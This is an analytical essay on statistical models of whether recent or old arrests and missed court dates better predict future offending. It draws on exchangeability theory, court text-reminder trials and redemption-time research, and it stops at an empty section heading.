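Risk can fall with offence-free time even if recent events predict no more than old ones. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), a review of the British Ministry of Justice's risk tools, reports that the risk of reoffending falls as offence-free time grows, and that including this time improves predictions for people in the middle of a sentence. It lists the absence of this measure from several tools as a shortcoming, which is a sensible criticism whether or not anyone's propensity to offend changes. But a population of people with constant rates of offending would produce both findings, so they can't settle whether a score should discount old events.

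The two explanations make different predictions about clean time before the events. If rates are constant, six clean years followed by three arrests predict the same risk as three arrests followed by six clean years. If recent events are more informative, the person with the recent arrests is at greater risk. The right test therefore compares people with the same number of events and the same time at risk, but with events at different points. For example, among people with three arrests in twelve years at risk, researchers could follow those whose arrests all came in the first six years and those whose arrests all came in the last six. Under constant rates, both groups should average the same number of arrests a year during the follow-up.

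A researcher can easily run a worse test by accident, by predicting new arrests from the number of past arrests and the time since the last one but leaving out time at risk. Suppose one person has three arrests in three years, the latest six months ago, and another has three arrests in twelve years, the latest nine years ago. With the gamma prior above, their expected rates are 0.8 and 0.29 a year. The second person's rate is lower only because T is larger. Across a whole dataset, time since the last arrest will tend to be longer for people with more time at risk, so it will seem to matter even if it adds nothing to the count and time at risk.

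Adding time at risk to the regression helps but may not be enough. The expected rate is a ratio, so a model that adds a term for the count to a term for time will estimate it slightly wrong. Time since the last arrest can then improve predictions by correcting some of that error. Matching people on the exact count and time at risk avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

### Pólya's urn

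Events can be exchangeable even when one raises the chance of later ones. For example, a missed court date might lead to a warrant, a night in jail and a lost job, which make the next hearing harder to attend.

The standard example is an urn devised by the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with five balls, one marked "miss" and four marked "attend". For each court date, we draw a ball at random, put it back and add another with the same mark. The chance of a miss is 1/5 at first and 2/6 after one miss, so each miss raises the chance of another.

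The order still doesn't matter. The probability of two misses and then an attended date is 1/5 × 2/6 × 4/7, and the probability of an attended date and then two misses is 4/5 × 1/6 × 2/7. Both equal 8/210, or about 4%, because the denominators are the same (the urn grows by one ball each time) and the numerators are the same three numbers in a different order.

After three misses and seven attended dates, in any order, the urn holds 15 balls, four of them marked "miss". The chance of another miss is therefore 4/15, the same estimate that the Beta(1,4) prior gives for Early and Late. The two models agree on every possible record. Fortini and Petrone explain that the urn began as a model of contagion, but Bayesian statisticians use it to describe learning, with the balls representing an observer's changing information about a fixed propensity.

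So court records alone can't show whether one miss makes another more likely or some people were always more likely to miss. An experiment could, for example by using text-message reminders to prevent some people's first miss. Under the urn model, those people would have fewer misses even after the reminders stopped, whereas with fixed propensities their later misses would be unaffected.

The urn stays exchangeable because the added balls never leave. A miss from nine years ago and a miss from last month each added one ball to the urn. If the balls wore out, recent misses would count for more.

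### What changes when records are short

De Finetti's theorem applies to infinite sequences, and its conclusion can fail for a finite record, such as a person's court dates. Suppose someone has two hearings at the same time in different buildings, attends one and misses the other, and is equally likely to attend either. The records MA and AM each have probability 1/2, so the two dates are exchangeable.

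No mixture of coins can produce this, as Gavalakis and colleagues show. The probability of missing both hearings would be the average of p², and the probability of attending both would be the average of (1 − p)². Both averages must be zero, so p would have to be 0 every time and also 1 every time, which is impossible. A miss at one hearing also proves that the person attended the other, whereas in an infinite exchangeable sequence a miss can never lower the estimated chance of a miss on another date.

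The failure shrinks if the record is the beginning of a much longer exchangeable one. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a limit on its size in 1980. If Early's ten dates and the next one are the start of an exchangeable record of n dates, then some mixture of coins gives every event involving those eleven dates a probability within 22/n of the true one. That limit is two percentage points for a record of 1,100 dates and 20 points for 110 dates. For 22 or fewer, it is uninformative. The actual error may be much smaller than these worst cases, but few defendants will ever have even 110 court dates. The idea of a fixed propensity therefore depends partly on imagining that the record could continue much longer than it will.

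If all eleven dates are exchangeable, the order of the first ten still doesn't affect the prediction for the eleventh. The chance that Early misses the eleventh date is the probability of Early's record followed by a miss, divided by the probability of Early's record. Rearranging the first ten dates changes neither probability. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) states that, under exchangeability, the probability of a finite yes-or-no record depends only on how many events it contains. Early and Late therefore get the same figure, although a short record can undermine the specific figure of 27%.

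### Partial exchangeability

Sometimes order matters, but only in a limited way. De Finetti considered events of several types, such as tosses of two coins that look almost alike. Tosses of the same coin are exchangeable with each other but not with tosses of the other coin, though the results for one coin are still evidence about the other. In court, the types might be hearings for traffic offences and hearings for felonies. The sufficient summary is then the count and the number of occasions for each type. The PSA treats missed dates similarly, with "past two years" and "older" as the two types, but it leaves out the number of occasions, and a miss changes type as it ages.

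Diaconis and Freedman studied a different version, in which each outcome may depend on the one before. For example, people who missed their last hearing may be more likely to miss the next because they are avoiding a warrant. In *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes*, Halberstam and Hutchcroft (2024) call a sequence of outcomes partially exchangeable if its probability depends only on its first outcome and its transition counts. These are the number of times a miss followed a miss, an attended date followed a miss, and so on.

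For example, MMAAMA and MAAMMA both start with a miss. In each, a miss is followed once by another miss and twice by an attended date, and an attended date is followed once by another attended date and once by a miss. They must therefore be equally likely, even though the two consecutive misses come at the start of one record and near the end of the other.

Diaconis and Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for partially exchangeable sequences. If such a sequence keeps returning to its first outcome, it behaves as if each person had two fixed propensities to miss, one for dates that follow a miss and one for dates that follow an attended date (a mixture of Markov chains). The requirement to keep returning excludes a person who misses exactly three dates and then attends forever. That record is partially exchangeable, but two fixed propensities can't guarantee that the misses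 stop at three. Halberstam and Hutchcroft settled a conjecture, open since 1980, about sequences that visit each state only a limited number of times. That case can't arise here, because an endless record with only two outcomes must repeat at least one of them forever.

With independent Beta(1,4) priors on the two propensities, Early and Late now get different predictions. Early attended the last date, so the prediction uses what happened after earlier attended dates. Early attended again all six times, so the chance of a miss is (1 + 0)/(5 + 6), or 9%. Late missed the last date, and both earlier misses were followed immediately by another miss, so the chance is (1 + 2)/(5 + 2), or 43%. Under full exchangeability, both chances were 27%.

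Even so, recency matters only through the latest outcome, which decides which propensity applies. If Late attends the next date, the predicted chance of a miss at the one after drops from 43% to (1 + 1)/(5 + 7), or 17%, because Late has missed one of the seven dates that followed an attended one. The evidence about each propensity keeps the same weight however old it is, so two consecutive misses from twenty years ago add as much to the transition counts as two from last year.

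## Why would a recent event predict more than an old one?

Recent events predict more than old ones when people change. A person's propensity may drift over the years, the behaviour may stop for good, or each event may make another more likely for a while. Any of these would make Late a worse risk than Early, but they have different implications for how to interpret the rest of the record. For example, if people stop for good, someone with four old events can be a better risk than someone with one.

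### Propensities that drift

Suppose a person's propensity changes a little each year and is as likely to rise as to fall. An old event is then good evidence of their propensity at the time, but weaker evidence of their propensity now.

The economist John Muth worked out the best forecast for a process like this in 1960. In Muth's model, each observation y is the sum of a level m and some noise e, and the level changes by a random amount u each period:

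yₜ = mₜ + eₜ, where mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Noise affects only one observation, but a change in the level is permanent. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of past observations, in which each observation has ω times the weight of the one after it, where ω is between 0 and 1.

The weights shrink exponentially because the forecaster repeats the same step every period:

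new estimate = ω × old estimate + (1 − ω) × new observation.

The old estimate already contains every earlier observation, so each update multiplies their weights by ω once more.

The best ω depends on how much the level moves compared with the noise. If the level never moves, ω is 1 and every observation counts equally, as in a plain count. If it moves a great deal, ω is close to 0 and almost all the weight falls on the latest observation. With one observation a year, the best ω is 0.8 when the variance of the yearly change is one-twentieth of the variance of the noise.

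Muth's model suits continuous measurements such as income. *Time series models for count or qualitative observations* (Harvey and Fernandes, 1989) adapted the approach to counts, and *Non-Gaussian structural time series models* (Fernandes, 1991) developed it for several kinds of data. For arrests, the method takes the estimate (a + n)/(b + T) from the constant-rate model and multiplies the top and bottom by ω at the end of each year. It then adds the new year's arrests to the top and one year to the bottom. If ω is 0.8, an estimate of 4/8 becomes 3.2/6.4. That is still 0.5 arrests a year, but it rests on less evidence, so the next year's arrests will change it more.

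The same method works for court dates. Give the latest date a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64 and so on. Late's three misses then add up to 2.44, Early's three to 0.51, and all ten dates to 4.46. With the Beta(1,4) prior, the chance of missing the next date is

(1 + 2.44)/(5 + 4.46) = 36% for Late, and (1 + 0.51)/(5 + 4.46) = 16% for Early.

The plain count gave both 27%. These figures give the prior its full weight, which makes sense if individuals change over time but the population as a whole doesn't. If the prior's weight also shrank with time, the estimates would be 50% and 13%.

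Under drift, the best summary of a record is the weighted number of misses together with the weighted number of court dates, so kept dates count for less as they age, just as misses do. If neither person has a court date for the next five years, Late's estimate falls from 36% to 28% and Early's rises from 16% to 18%, because both move back towards the 20% average. A score that reduced the weight of only the misses over time would lower both estimates.

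Fading also limits how much evidence a record can provide. With ω at 0.8, the weights of even an endless record add up to only 5, so someone who has attended every date for forty years still has an estimate of about 10%.

Exponential weights are best only for particular kinds of change. *Conditions for the optimality of exponential smoothing forecast procedures* (1978) proves that a widely used family of these methods is optimal only for a limited class of processes, so anyone who uses them is tacitly assuming such a process. Drift that is as likely to go up as down describes offending poorly if most people offend less as they age. The weights also react slowly to sudden change. If someone who had always missed court started attending every date, perhaps after treatment for an addiction, three attended dates would lower the estimate only from 60% to 36%.

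### Behaviour that stops for good

Some of the most detailed models of sudden stopping come from marketing. An online shop can't tell whether a customer who hasn't bought anything recently has left for good or is just between purchases. *"Counting Your Customers" the Easy Way* (Fader, Hardie and Lee, 2003) introduces the BG/NBD model to estimate the chance that such a customer is still active. Using it for arrests or missed court dates is only an analogy, but the problem is similar, since a court can't see whether someone has changed for good either.

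In the model, an active person produces events at a constant rate λ. After each event, the person stops for good with probability p. Both numbers vary between people, independently of each other. The rates follow a gamma distribution with parameters r and α, and the stopping probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. (In the constant-rate model, *a* and *b* described the rate.)

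Suppose someone has x events in T years, the last of them at time tₓ. For a given λ and p, the likelihood of the record is

(1 − p)ˣ λˣ e^(−λT) + p(1 − p)ˣ⁻¹ λˣ e^(−λtₓ).

The first part covers the possibility that the person is still active and has simply had a quiet spell since tₓ. The second covers the possibility that the person stopped right after the last event. The dates of the earlier events appear in neither part, so the count, the time of the last event and the total time are sufficient. Averaging over the possible values of λ and p gives the chance that a person with at least one event is still active:

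P(active) = 1 / [1 + a/(b + x − 1) × ((α + T)/(α + tₓ))^(r + x)].

With r = 1 and α = 2, active people average 0.5 events a year, and with a = 1 and b = 3, a quarter of people stop after their first event. We follow two people for ten years, and each has their last event at the end of year 2. For a person with one event, the chance of still being active is 1/(1 + 1/3 × 3²), or 25%. For a person with four, it is 1/(1 + 1/6 × 3⁵), or about 2%.

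Four events in two years suggest a high rate, and a person with that rate who was still active would probably have had another event in the next eight years. For someone who remains active, the chance of eight quiet years is 1 in 9 after one early event but only 1 in 243 after four. The quiet spell is therefore much stronger evidence that a person has stopped if they had four early events than if they had one.

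The expected rate of new events is the chance that a person is active multiplied by (r + x)/(α + T), the expected rate for an active person.

| Last event | One event: chance still active | One event: expected rate a year | Four events: chance still active | Four events: expected rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 25% | 0.04 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Year 6 | 57% | 0.10 | 44% | 0.18 |
| Year 9.5 | 73% | 0.12 | 83% | 0.35 |

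When the last event was at year 2, the person with four events has about a quarter of the risk of the person with one. If people never stopped having events, the person with four would have two and a half times the risk, with an expected rate of 0.42 against 0.17. When the last event was six months ago, the quiet spell is too short to be much evidence that either person has stopped, so more events mean more risk, as usual. When it was at year 6, the person with four events is less likely to still be active, but their risk is higher overall because their rate, if active, would be much higher.

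R Documentation's *bgnbd.PAlive*, the manual page for a software version of the model, calls the reversal the "increasing frequency paradox". Its example uses Fader and colleagues' parameter estimates for online CD buyers. With those parameters, a customer whose last purchase came in week 30 of 39 has a 71% chance of still being active if they have made five repeat purchases, but a 20% chance if they have made twenty.

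Court dates are separate occasions, so the model in Fader (2012) is a closer match, because it replaces continuous time with a series of yes-or-no opportunities. A simplified version for Early and Late assumes that people's propensities follow the Beta(1,4) prior and that after each court date a person has a 10% chance of never missing another. Late missed the latest date, so Late can't have stopped missing dates before then, and the chance of missing the next one is 0.9 × 4/15, or 24%. Early has attended seven in a row, so the chance that Early is still someone who misses dates is 7%, and the chance of missing the next one is only 2%. Both estimates are below the plain count's 27%, whereas drift raised Late's to 36%.

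Fader and colleagues tested their model on 2,357 customers of the CD shop. They fitted it to 39 weeks of purchases, and their forecast of total purchases over the next 39 weeks was only 4% too low. But they also simulated markets in which customers could leave at any time, and the model did worst when few people bought anything and those who did bought little. Court records can be similarly sparse. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 70% of the public defender clients studied in Santa Clara County, California, had no warrant for a missed court date in the previous five years.

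The model also assumes that a person can stop only after an event, so someone with no events must still be active. In the ten-year example, that person's expected rate is 1/12, or 0.08 a year, twice the rate of someone with a single event at year 2. A court that applied this literally would treat a clean record as worse than an old conviction. In *New Perspectives on Customer "Death"*, Jerath, Fader and Hardie (2011) tie stopping to calendar time instead of to purchases, so frequent buyers don't get more chances to leave than occasional ones. That assumption is more plausible for people who stop offending because they get a job or turn 30.

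Criminologists have models with similar parts. In the "criminal career" framework that Alfred Blumstein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, an active offender commits crimes at some rate until the career ends. Researchers call the lasting end of offending *desistance*. But John Laub and Robert Sampson, who followed a group of delinquent boys into old age, describe it as a gradual process, which is closer to downward drift. People also relapse, which the marketing model rules out. And police miss many crimes, whereas a shop records every purchase, so someone with no recorded offenses for eight years may still have committed some in that time.

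The reversal is especially fragile because it depends on events arriving at a steady rate until they stop. If the four early events all happened in one month, they don't show that the person had a high rate, and the eight quiet years are less surprising.

### Events that briefly raise the risk

Events might come in bursts because each one helps to cause the next. In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described *self-exciting* processes, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use them to model aftershocks. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the years since each past event, a simple version is

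current rate = μ + κ × 2^(−g₁/h) + κ × 2^(−g₂/h) + …

Here μ is the person's base rate, κ is the boost from a new event, and h is the time a boost takes to halve.

Suppose the base rate is 0.2 arrests a year, and each arrest raises the rate by 0.5, an increase that halves every six months. The rate is 0.7 just after a first arrest, 0.45 six months later and 0.23 after two years. If police had arrested Early and Late on the days of their missed court dates, Late's current rate would be 0.53 a year and Early's would be back to 0.20.

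With these numbers, each arrest directly causes 0.36 further arrests on average. Those cause others, so the long-run average is 0.31 arrests a year instead of 0.2. If the boost were above about 1.4 a year, each arrest would directly cause more than one other on average, and the number of arrests would grow without limit. No real record can grow that way for long, so an estimate in that range is a sign that the model is wrong.

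An event could plausibly raise the risk of another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite earlier research linking pretrial detention to lost housing, family strain, lower employment and more reoffending. In Santa Clara, half of the public defender's clients who got a warrant for a missed court date between 2019 and 2021 went to jail on that warrant within two years. A warrant can also turn an ordinary traffic stop into an arrest, which adds an event to the record even if the person has done nothing new.

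If everyone had the same base rate, the best summary would be the decay-weighted sum of past events, and the number of quiet years or attended court dates would add nothing. But base rates differ, and old events remain evidence about them after the boosts have died away. The best score would then combine a short-lived weight for recent events with an estimate of the base rate from the whole record. The PSA does roughly this by assigning separate points for recent and older missed court dates. Bursts make the base rate harder to estimate because some events in a burst are consequences of others, so four arrests in one month suggest a lower base rate than four arrests in four separate years.

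An event can also lower the risk. A night in jail may frighten someone into attending court, and a long sentence leaves less free time in which to miss a court date. A model in which events can only raise the risk would then give recent events too much weight.

### Lasting differences or effects of past events?

It is hard to tell whether one event makes another more likely or whether people have lasting differences in risk, as Pólya's urn illustrates. Suppose half of defendants have a 10% chance of missing each court date and the other half have a 50% chance. Among people who missed their last date, 43% will miss the next, compared with 24% of those who attended. In this example, a miss doesn't change anyone's later risk, although it appears to nearly double it.

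Statisticians first studied this problem in accidents at work and on the road. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness. 2. True or False Contagion*, framed it as a choice between true contagion, in which one accident leads to another, and false contagion, in which some people are just more accident-prone. Kemp and Kemp (2005), in *Accident Proneness*, review five competing explanations, including pure chance and "spells" of accidents, and note that more than one can produce the same distribution of accident counts. They conclude that attempts to identify the right model, to change behaviour and prevent accidents, have been largely ineffective.

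The economist James Heckman called the two explanations heterogeneity and state dependence. He warned that researchers who don't account for lasting differences between people will mistake them for effects of past events. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Raymond Paternoster applied the distinction to delinquency in 1991, asking whether past offending predicts future offending because it changes people or because the people who offend were already more likely to do so.

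Exact dates help more than totals. If recent events predict more among people with the same count and time at risk, something must be changing, but dates alone may not show what. Suppose someone misses three court dates in the year after an eviction and none before or since. The eviction may have raised their propensity to miss court for a year, or it may have caused the first miss, which led to a warrant and then to the other two. Both explanations fit the same record. A researcher can fit a statistical model that gives each person their own base rate and look for increases above it, but with ten court dates per person, the answer will depend heavily on the model's assumptions about drift.

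Preventing some events at random would separate Pólya's urn from fixed propensities, and it can also distinguish several of the other processes. The table shows what each process predicts if a court prevents one miss and then withdraws its help.

| Process | Effect on the person's later risk |
|---|---|
| Fixed propensity | None |
| Drift | None |
| Stopping at some point in time | None |
| Stopping only after an event | Higher, because the person loses a chance to stop |
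| Self-exciting | Lower for a while |
| Pólya's urn | Lower for good |

### Court reminders as a test

Trials of text-message reminders come close to that experiment and give a rough idea of how many missed dates result from circumstances such as forgetting or a clash with work. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five earlier randomised trials of text reminders for defendants, by Chivers and Barnes, Lowenkamp and colleagues, Fishbane and colleagues, Owens and Sloan, and Emanuel and Ho (*Tripping through Hoops*, 2022). The table also includes Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' own trial. The outcome was missed dates in some trials and warrants in others. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the texts had no effect.

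| Trial | People | Rate without texts | Change with texts (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 | 0.51 |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 | 0.07 |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 20,234 | 37.9% | −9.9 | Under 0.01 |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 | Under 0.01 |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 | 0.08 |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 | Under 0.01 |

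In the three trials with clear results, texts prevented between a fifth and two-fifths of misses. A reminder wouldn't change the minds of people who planned to flee, so at least that share of misses probably had more ordinary causes. The share could be larger, because texts don't help people who lack bus fare or a babysitter, and some of the phone numbers were wrong. In Emanuel and Ho's trial, among cases where a miss led to a warrant, about half of the improvement came from people rescheduling their hearing instead of attending on the original date.

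Recent policy guides also treat many missed hearings as unintentional. The behavioural-design organisation ideas42 (2025) recommends sending texts seven, three and one days before a hearing, partly to prevent last-minute forgetfulness. Texas Appleseed's *A Gentle Nudge* (2026) urges Texas courts to join the state's reminder programme. Cicero Institute's *The Case for Opt-Out Court Notification Systems* (2026) describes the newer text-message trials as successful. That description is fair for the largest trials, but the results of three of the six trials above could easily be due to chance.

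A missed court date can result from someone's circumstances and still predict another. Forgetful people tend to stay forgetful, and someone without a car this year may not have one next year. In Santa Clara, clients with warrants on 30% of their court dates in the past five years had about 2.4 times the odds of a new warrant compared with similar clients who had no warrants in that period. Once the model included this rate, the number of past warrants added almost no predictive information, as we would expect if people's chances of missing court stay fairly stable over five years.

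Circumstances that can change also predicted warrants. Each extra year since the office had last updated a client's phone number multiplied the odds of a warrant by about 1.7, and having a home address on file nearly halved them. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with a propensity that changes as a person's life becomes more or less settled.

Reminders may change how well an old missed court date predicts a new one. Among Emanuel and Ho's less serious cases, where a miss led to automatic conviction, people with an earlier failure to appear were 5.9 percentage points more likely to miss court than people without one. Text reminders reduced their misses by an extra 3.4 points, which removed more than half of that gap. The old miss therefore partly predicted how much a person needed a reminder. In cases where a miss led to a warrant, though, only 22% of the people whose misses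 the texts prevented had an earlier failure to appear, compared with 45% of everyone who missed court without texts. Repeat misses in those cases seem to have had causes that a text couldn't fix.

Emanuel and Ho also used their trial to test whether one miss leads to further trouble. The trial assigned texts at random, so if misses cause later arrests, the group that got texts should have fewer arrests. Where a miss triggered a warrant, they found no effect on jail bookings or new court cases. Many people instead went to the jail voluntarily, filled in paperwork and got a new court date without being locked up. Where a miss led to automatic conviction, it cost people about $80 more in fines and fees.

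This is weaker evidence against a large boost than it sounds. Only 3.5% of people in the warrant cases got a new case within a year, and the texts prevented a miss for only about 6 people in 100. A rough calculation from these figures gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the effect of a single miss, so the trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling of the risk. The police there also didn't search for people with these warrants. In Santa Clara, where a miss more often led to jail, texts cut the share of clients jailed over a missed court date from 6.6% to 5.2%.

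The most important question for an FTA score is whether one missed date makes the next more likely, which new cases and jail bookings don't measure. Emanuel and Ho's trial can't test this well, because people who got texts for one case also got them for any later case. The Santa Clara trial came closer by accident. After a first phase with 2,387 clients, the public defender began texting both groups, so any later difference between them would have to come from that first phase. But if reminders prevented misses at the same rate as in the whole trial, they stopped only about 30 first-date warrants in that phase. Even if each of those misses would have raised the chance of another by 10 percentage points, the later difference would be about three people out of 1,200.

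## How fast does an old record lose its predictive value?

After a single arrest in early adulthood, most of the extra risk of another arrest is gone within about six to ten arrest-free years. A long record stays informative for much longer, sometimes more than twenty years. *Redemption time* is researchers' term for how long it takes a person with a record to become about as risky as some comparison group. It depends heavily on which group they choose.

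The studies all find that people who have gone longer without an arrest are less likely to be arrested again, but few show that individuals change. The average risk among people with no new arrest would fall even if each person's risk stayed constant, because those with high arrest rates are soon rearrested and leave the group.

### A single early arrest

Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway (2006), in *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism*, asked whether the risk for people with an old arrest ever falls to that of people with no arrests. They used the records of 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958. Just after an arrest, the two groups had very different risks. The gap narrowed quickly, and after six or seven years the risks were very similar.

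Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway found much the same in police contacts for a group born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin. Their early abstract estimates that an old record loses its predictive value after about seven years, and the published article, *Enduring risk?* (2007), reports little to no distinguishable difference between people with old records and people without one. In his 2008 statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Bushway said that risk is up to ten times higher immediately after an arrest, and that for young first-time offenders it falls to the level of people with no record in roughly six to eight years.

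Sedgwick (2010), in *Overview of Selected Current Research*, a critique written for a trade association whose members sell background checks, points out that a Philadelphia man with one arrest at 18 and seven clean years still had a 2% chance of arrest in the next four months, twice the risk of a man with no record. Over the next two years his risk was 7.2%, which Sedgwick gives as five and a half times the risk without a record. These ratios are hard to reconcile, since they imply that men with no record had a 1% risk over four months but only 1.3% over two years. But Sedgwick is right that the risks were still not equal, even if they were "very similar".

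This kind of convergence can occur even if nobody changes. Suppose 95% of 18-year-olds have a constant rate of 0.01 arrests a year and 5% have a constant rate of 0.5. Someone with an arrest at 18 has an expected rate of 0.37 a year, more than ten times the 0.03 for someone without one. After ten years without an arrest, the expected rates are 0.019 and 0.010, a ratio of less than two.

### New York's first arrests of 1980

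Researchers need a very large starting group to study people who stay clean for decades, because so many drop out along the way. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) started with more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State came in 1980, and had 27 years of later records. They calculated the *hazard*, the chance that a person still free of new arrests gets one in a given year, and compared it with the number of arrests per person among New Yorkers of the same age. The table shows how many clean years it took for the hazard to fall to that level.

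| First arrest | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

At these points the chance of an arrest within the year was still between 8.6% and 10.5%, which many employers would consider high. The general population's risk is this high because it includes people with recent arrests and long records. The benchmark also counts every arrest, so someone arrested four times in a year adds four to it, while the hazard counts only a person's next arrest. This mismatch overstates the general population's relative risk and makes the redemption times too short.

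People who have never been arrested are a much stricter comparison group. Blumstein and Nakamura estimated that this group's risk of arrest was under 3% a year even at age 16 and fell with age. The risk for people first arrested at 18 came close to this level but stayed above it even after twenty years. There is therefore no crossing point, and someone has to decide how large a gap between the two groups to tolerate.

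If an employer accepts a risk five percentage points higher than that of a never-arrested person of the same age, the redemption time after a first arrest at 18 is 4.8 years for property crime and 8.0 years for violent crime. These figures use the top of the 95% confidence interval, so they suit a cautious employer. With the central estimate, the times fall to 4.2 and 7.0 years.

When the never-arrested risk is under 3%, a tolerance of five percentage points can mean accepting more than two and a half times that risk. Sedgwick objects that the article doesn't explain why an employer should accept this. Sedgwick reads the article's chart as showing that someone first arrested at 18 would need about 23 clean years to match the risk of someone never arrested.

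### Choosing a threshold

Blumstein and Nakamura (2012) used fixed thresholds instead in a later report, *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*. They calculated how long the annual risk of a new arrest took to fall below 10% and below 3% for people whose first arrest in New York came in 1980, 1985 or 1990 and led to a conviction. The table gives the average across the three arrest years for people first arrested at 19 or 20.

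| First arrest | Clean years until risk is below 10% | Clean years until risk is below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| Property crime | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Drug crime | 4.0 | 11.6 |

The threshold affects the redemption time far more here than the year of the arrest does. Lowering it from 10% to 3% nearly triples the time, while the times for the three arrest years differ by at most 2.4 years. Blumstein and Nakamura also found reasonably similar redemption times in Florida and Illinois.

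Some researchers avoid setting a threshold by asking when the difference between two groups stops being statistically detectable. Blumstein and Nakamura criticise this approach because differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample, so people in it seem to become safe sooner. A study with few enough people could detect no difference after a year. Their own method requires positive evidence that the difference is small, so a smaller sample lengthens the redemption time.

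Researchers also have to choose a comparison group. DeWitt notes in *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* that they have mostly compared people with records to others of the same age. But employers rarely choose between two applicants of the same age. A 41-year-old with one arrest at 18 may be a lower risk than an 18-year-old with none, as Sedgwick acknowledges. In the 2008 statement, Bushway suggested comparing applicants with the company's current employees, who also pose some risk.

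Summaries of this research often give a single range, such as the average of seven to ten years in Denver (2017), *Evaluating the Impact of "Old" Criminal Conviction Decision Guidelines*. Such a range is a useful rough guide for people with one early arrest, but it depends on all these choices. Rules in use may have even less evidence behind them. The US Transportation Security Administration refused port-security passes to people with certain convictions in the previous seven years, and Blumstein and Nakamura knew of no empirical analysis supporting that number.

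### What the records miss

An arrest record reflects police activity as well as a person's behaviour. Among people in New York whose first arrest was for drugs in 1985, the risk of a new arrest rose after about ten years without one. That could be chance, but Blumstein and Nakamura note that police were making more marijuana arrests by then. If that explains the increase, people's recorded risk rose without any change in their behaviour.

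People who move away can also appear to have stopped offending. Blumstein and Nakamura cite one study in which 7.6% of released prisoners had a new arrest in another state, and another in which roughly 10% did within three years. They warn that the error could be fairly large in New York City because it is so close to other states. Deaths have the same effect if researchers keep counting the dead as arrest-free. If a fifth of the people with no recorded new arrest after twenty years have died or left, a measured annual risk of 2% is 2.5% among those who remain.

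Time in prison also inflates clean time, although this matters less for first arrests. Only about 10% of people first arrested for robbery in 1980 went to prison, and leaving them out made no important difference. Sealed records have the opposite effect. New York's data excluded people whose only arrests were sealed, and these people probably had fewer arrests than most. Excluding them makes the remaining group look riskier and makes redemption appear to take longer.

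Using convictions instead of arrests avoids counting people whom police arrested by mistake, but it misses more real offending. It also changes who is in the sample. Blumstein and Nakamura expected redemption times to be longer for people with a conviction than for everyone with an arrest, because some of those arrested had done nothing.

### Change or sorting

Kurlychek, Bushway and Brame (2017), in *Long-term crime desistance and recidivism patterns*, conclude that the risk of reoffending seems to decline gradually because the mix of people changes, rather than because each person's risk declines. They followed people with felony convictions in Essex County, New Jersey, for 18 years and fitted several statistical models to the time until reoffending. In the best-fitting model, risk reaches a turning point and then declines for a long time, which suggests that active offenders gradually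 become less risky. But a simpler model with two groups fitted almost as well overall and better in the later years.

Blumstein and Nakamura's figures for 962 people from Essex County show how much sorting can lower a group's risk. Over more than twenty years, 30% had no new arrest, and half of the others were arrested within 2.2 years. If the 30% had already stopped for good when the follow-up began, and everyone else had the same constant rate, that rate would have to be about 0.32 arrests a year to match the 2.2 years. The chance of an arrest would then be 19% in the first year for the whole group, but only 2.5% in the eleventh year for those with no arrest in the first ten.

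This rough model also gives a 9% risk of at least one arrest in the ten years after that. In the data, 3.3% of those who stayed clean for ten years had a new conviction in the next ten. Since many arrests don't lead to a conviction, the two figures may be roughly consistent.

People can still change even when this kind of sorting occurs. The people in the 30% had felony convictions, so they had presumably stopped at some point, perhaps when they were arrested or tried. The Essex results are evidence against the idea that most people's risk declines slowly over the following years, but they provide little evidence about whether people stop suddenly.

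Researchers could use the New York records that Blumstein and Nakamura collected to run the sharper test, which holds the number of arrests and the time at risk fixed and varies only the date of arrest. For example, they could compare people born in 1961 whose only adult arrest by 1990 was in 1980 with those whose only one was in 1985. The published redemption times can't show whether the date itself matters, because they measure each group's risk from the date of its own first arrest.

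### Longer records and later convictions

The first-arrest studies leave out repeat offenders, the people most affected by rules on old convictions. Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) included them in *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks*, using long-term data on people convicted in the Netherlands. They compared people with convictions to people without any, grouping the convicted people by age at last conviction and number of earlier convictions.

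Young people with a first conviction took about ten years to resemble people with no convictions. Older people took considerably less time. People with extensive records took more than twenty years or never did.

A population with constant rates would produce all three findings. With the constant-rate estimate (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *T*) and the same prior as before (*a* = 1, *b* = 2), a person with one conviction needs 18 years at risk before the expected rate falls to 0.1 a year, while a person with five needs 58. Someone first convicted at 40 has already spent most of the 18 years without a conviction, so he or she needs less clean time afterwards. And a person with five convictions always has six times the expected rate of someone with none and the same time at risk, although the absolute gap shrinks every year.

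The Dutch results fit less well with the stopping model, in which a long quiet spell can leave a person with four early events at lower risk than a person with one. If that reversal were common for convictions, people with long records should reach the risk level of the unconvicted sooner than novices, but they took at least twice as long. Some may well have stopped for good, but enough others must have stayed active, or started again after a long break, to keep the group's risk up.

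### Resetting the risk at the date of the check

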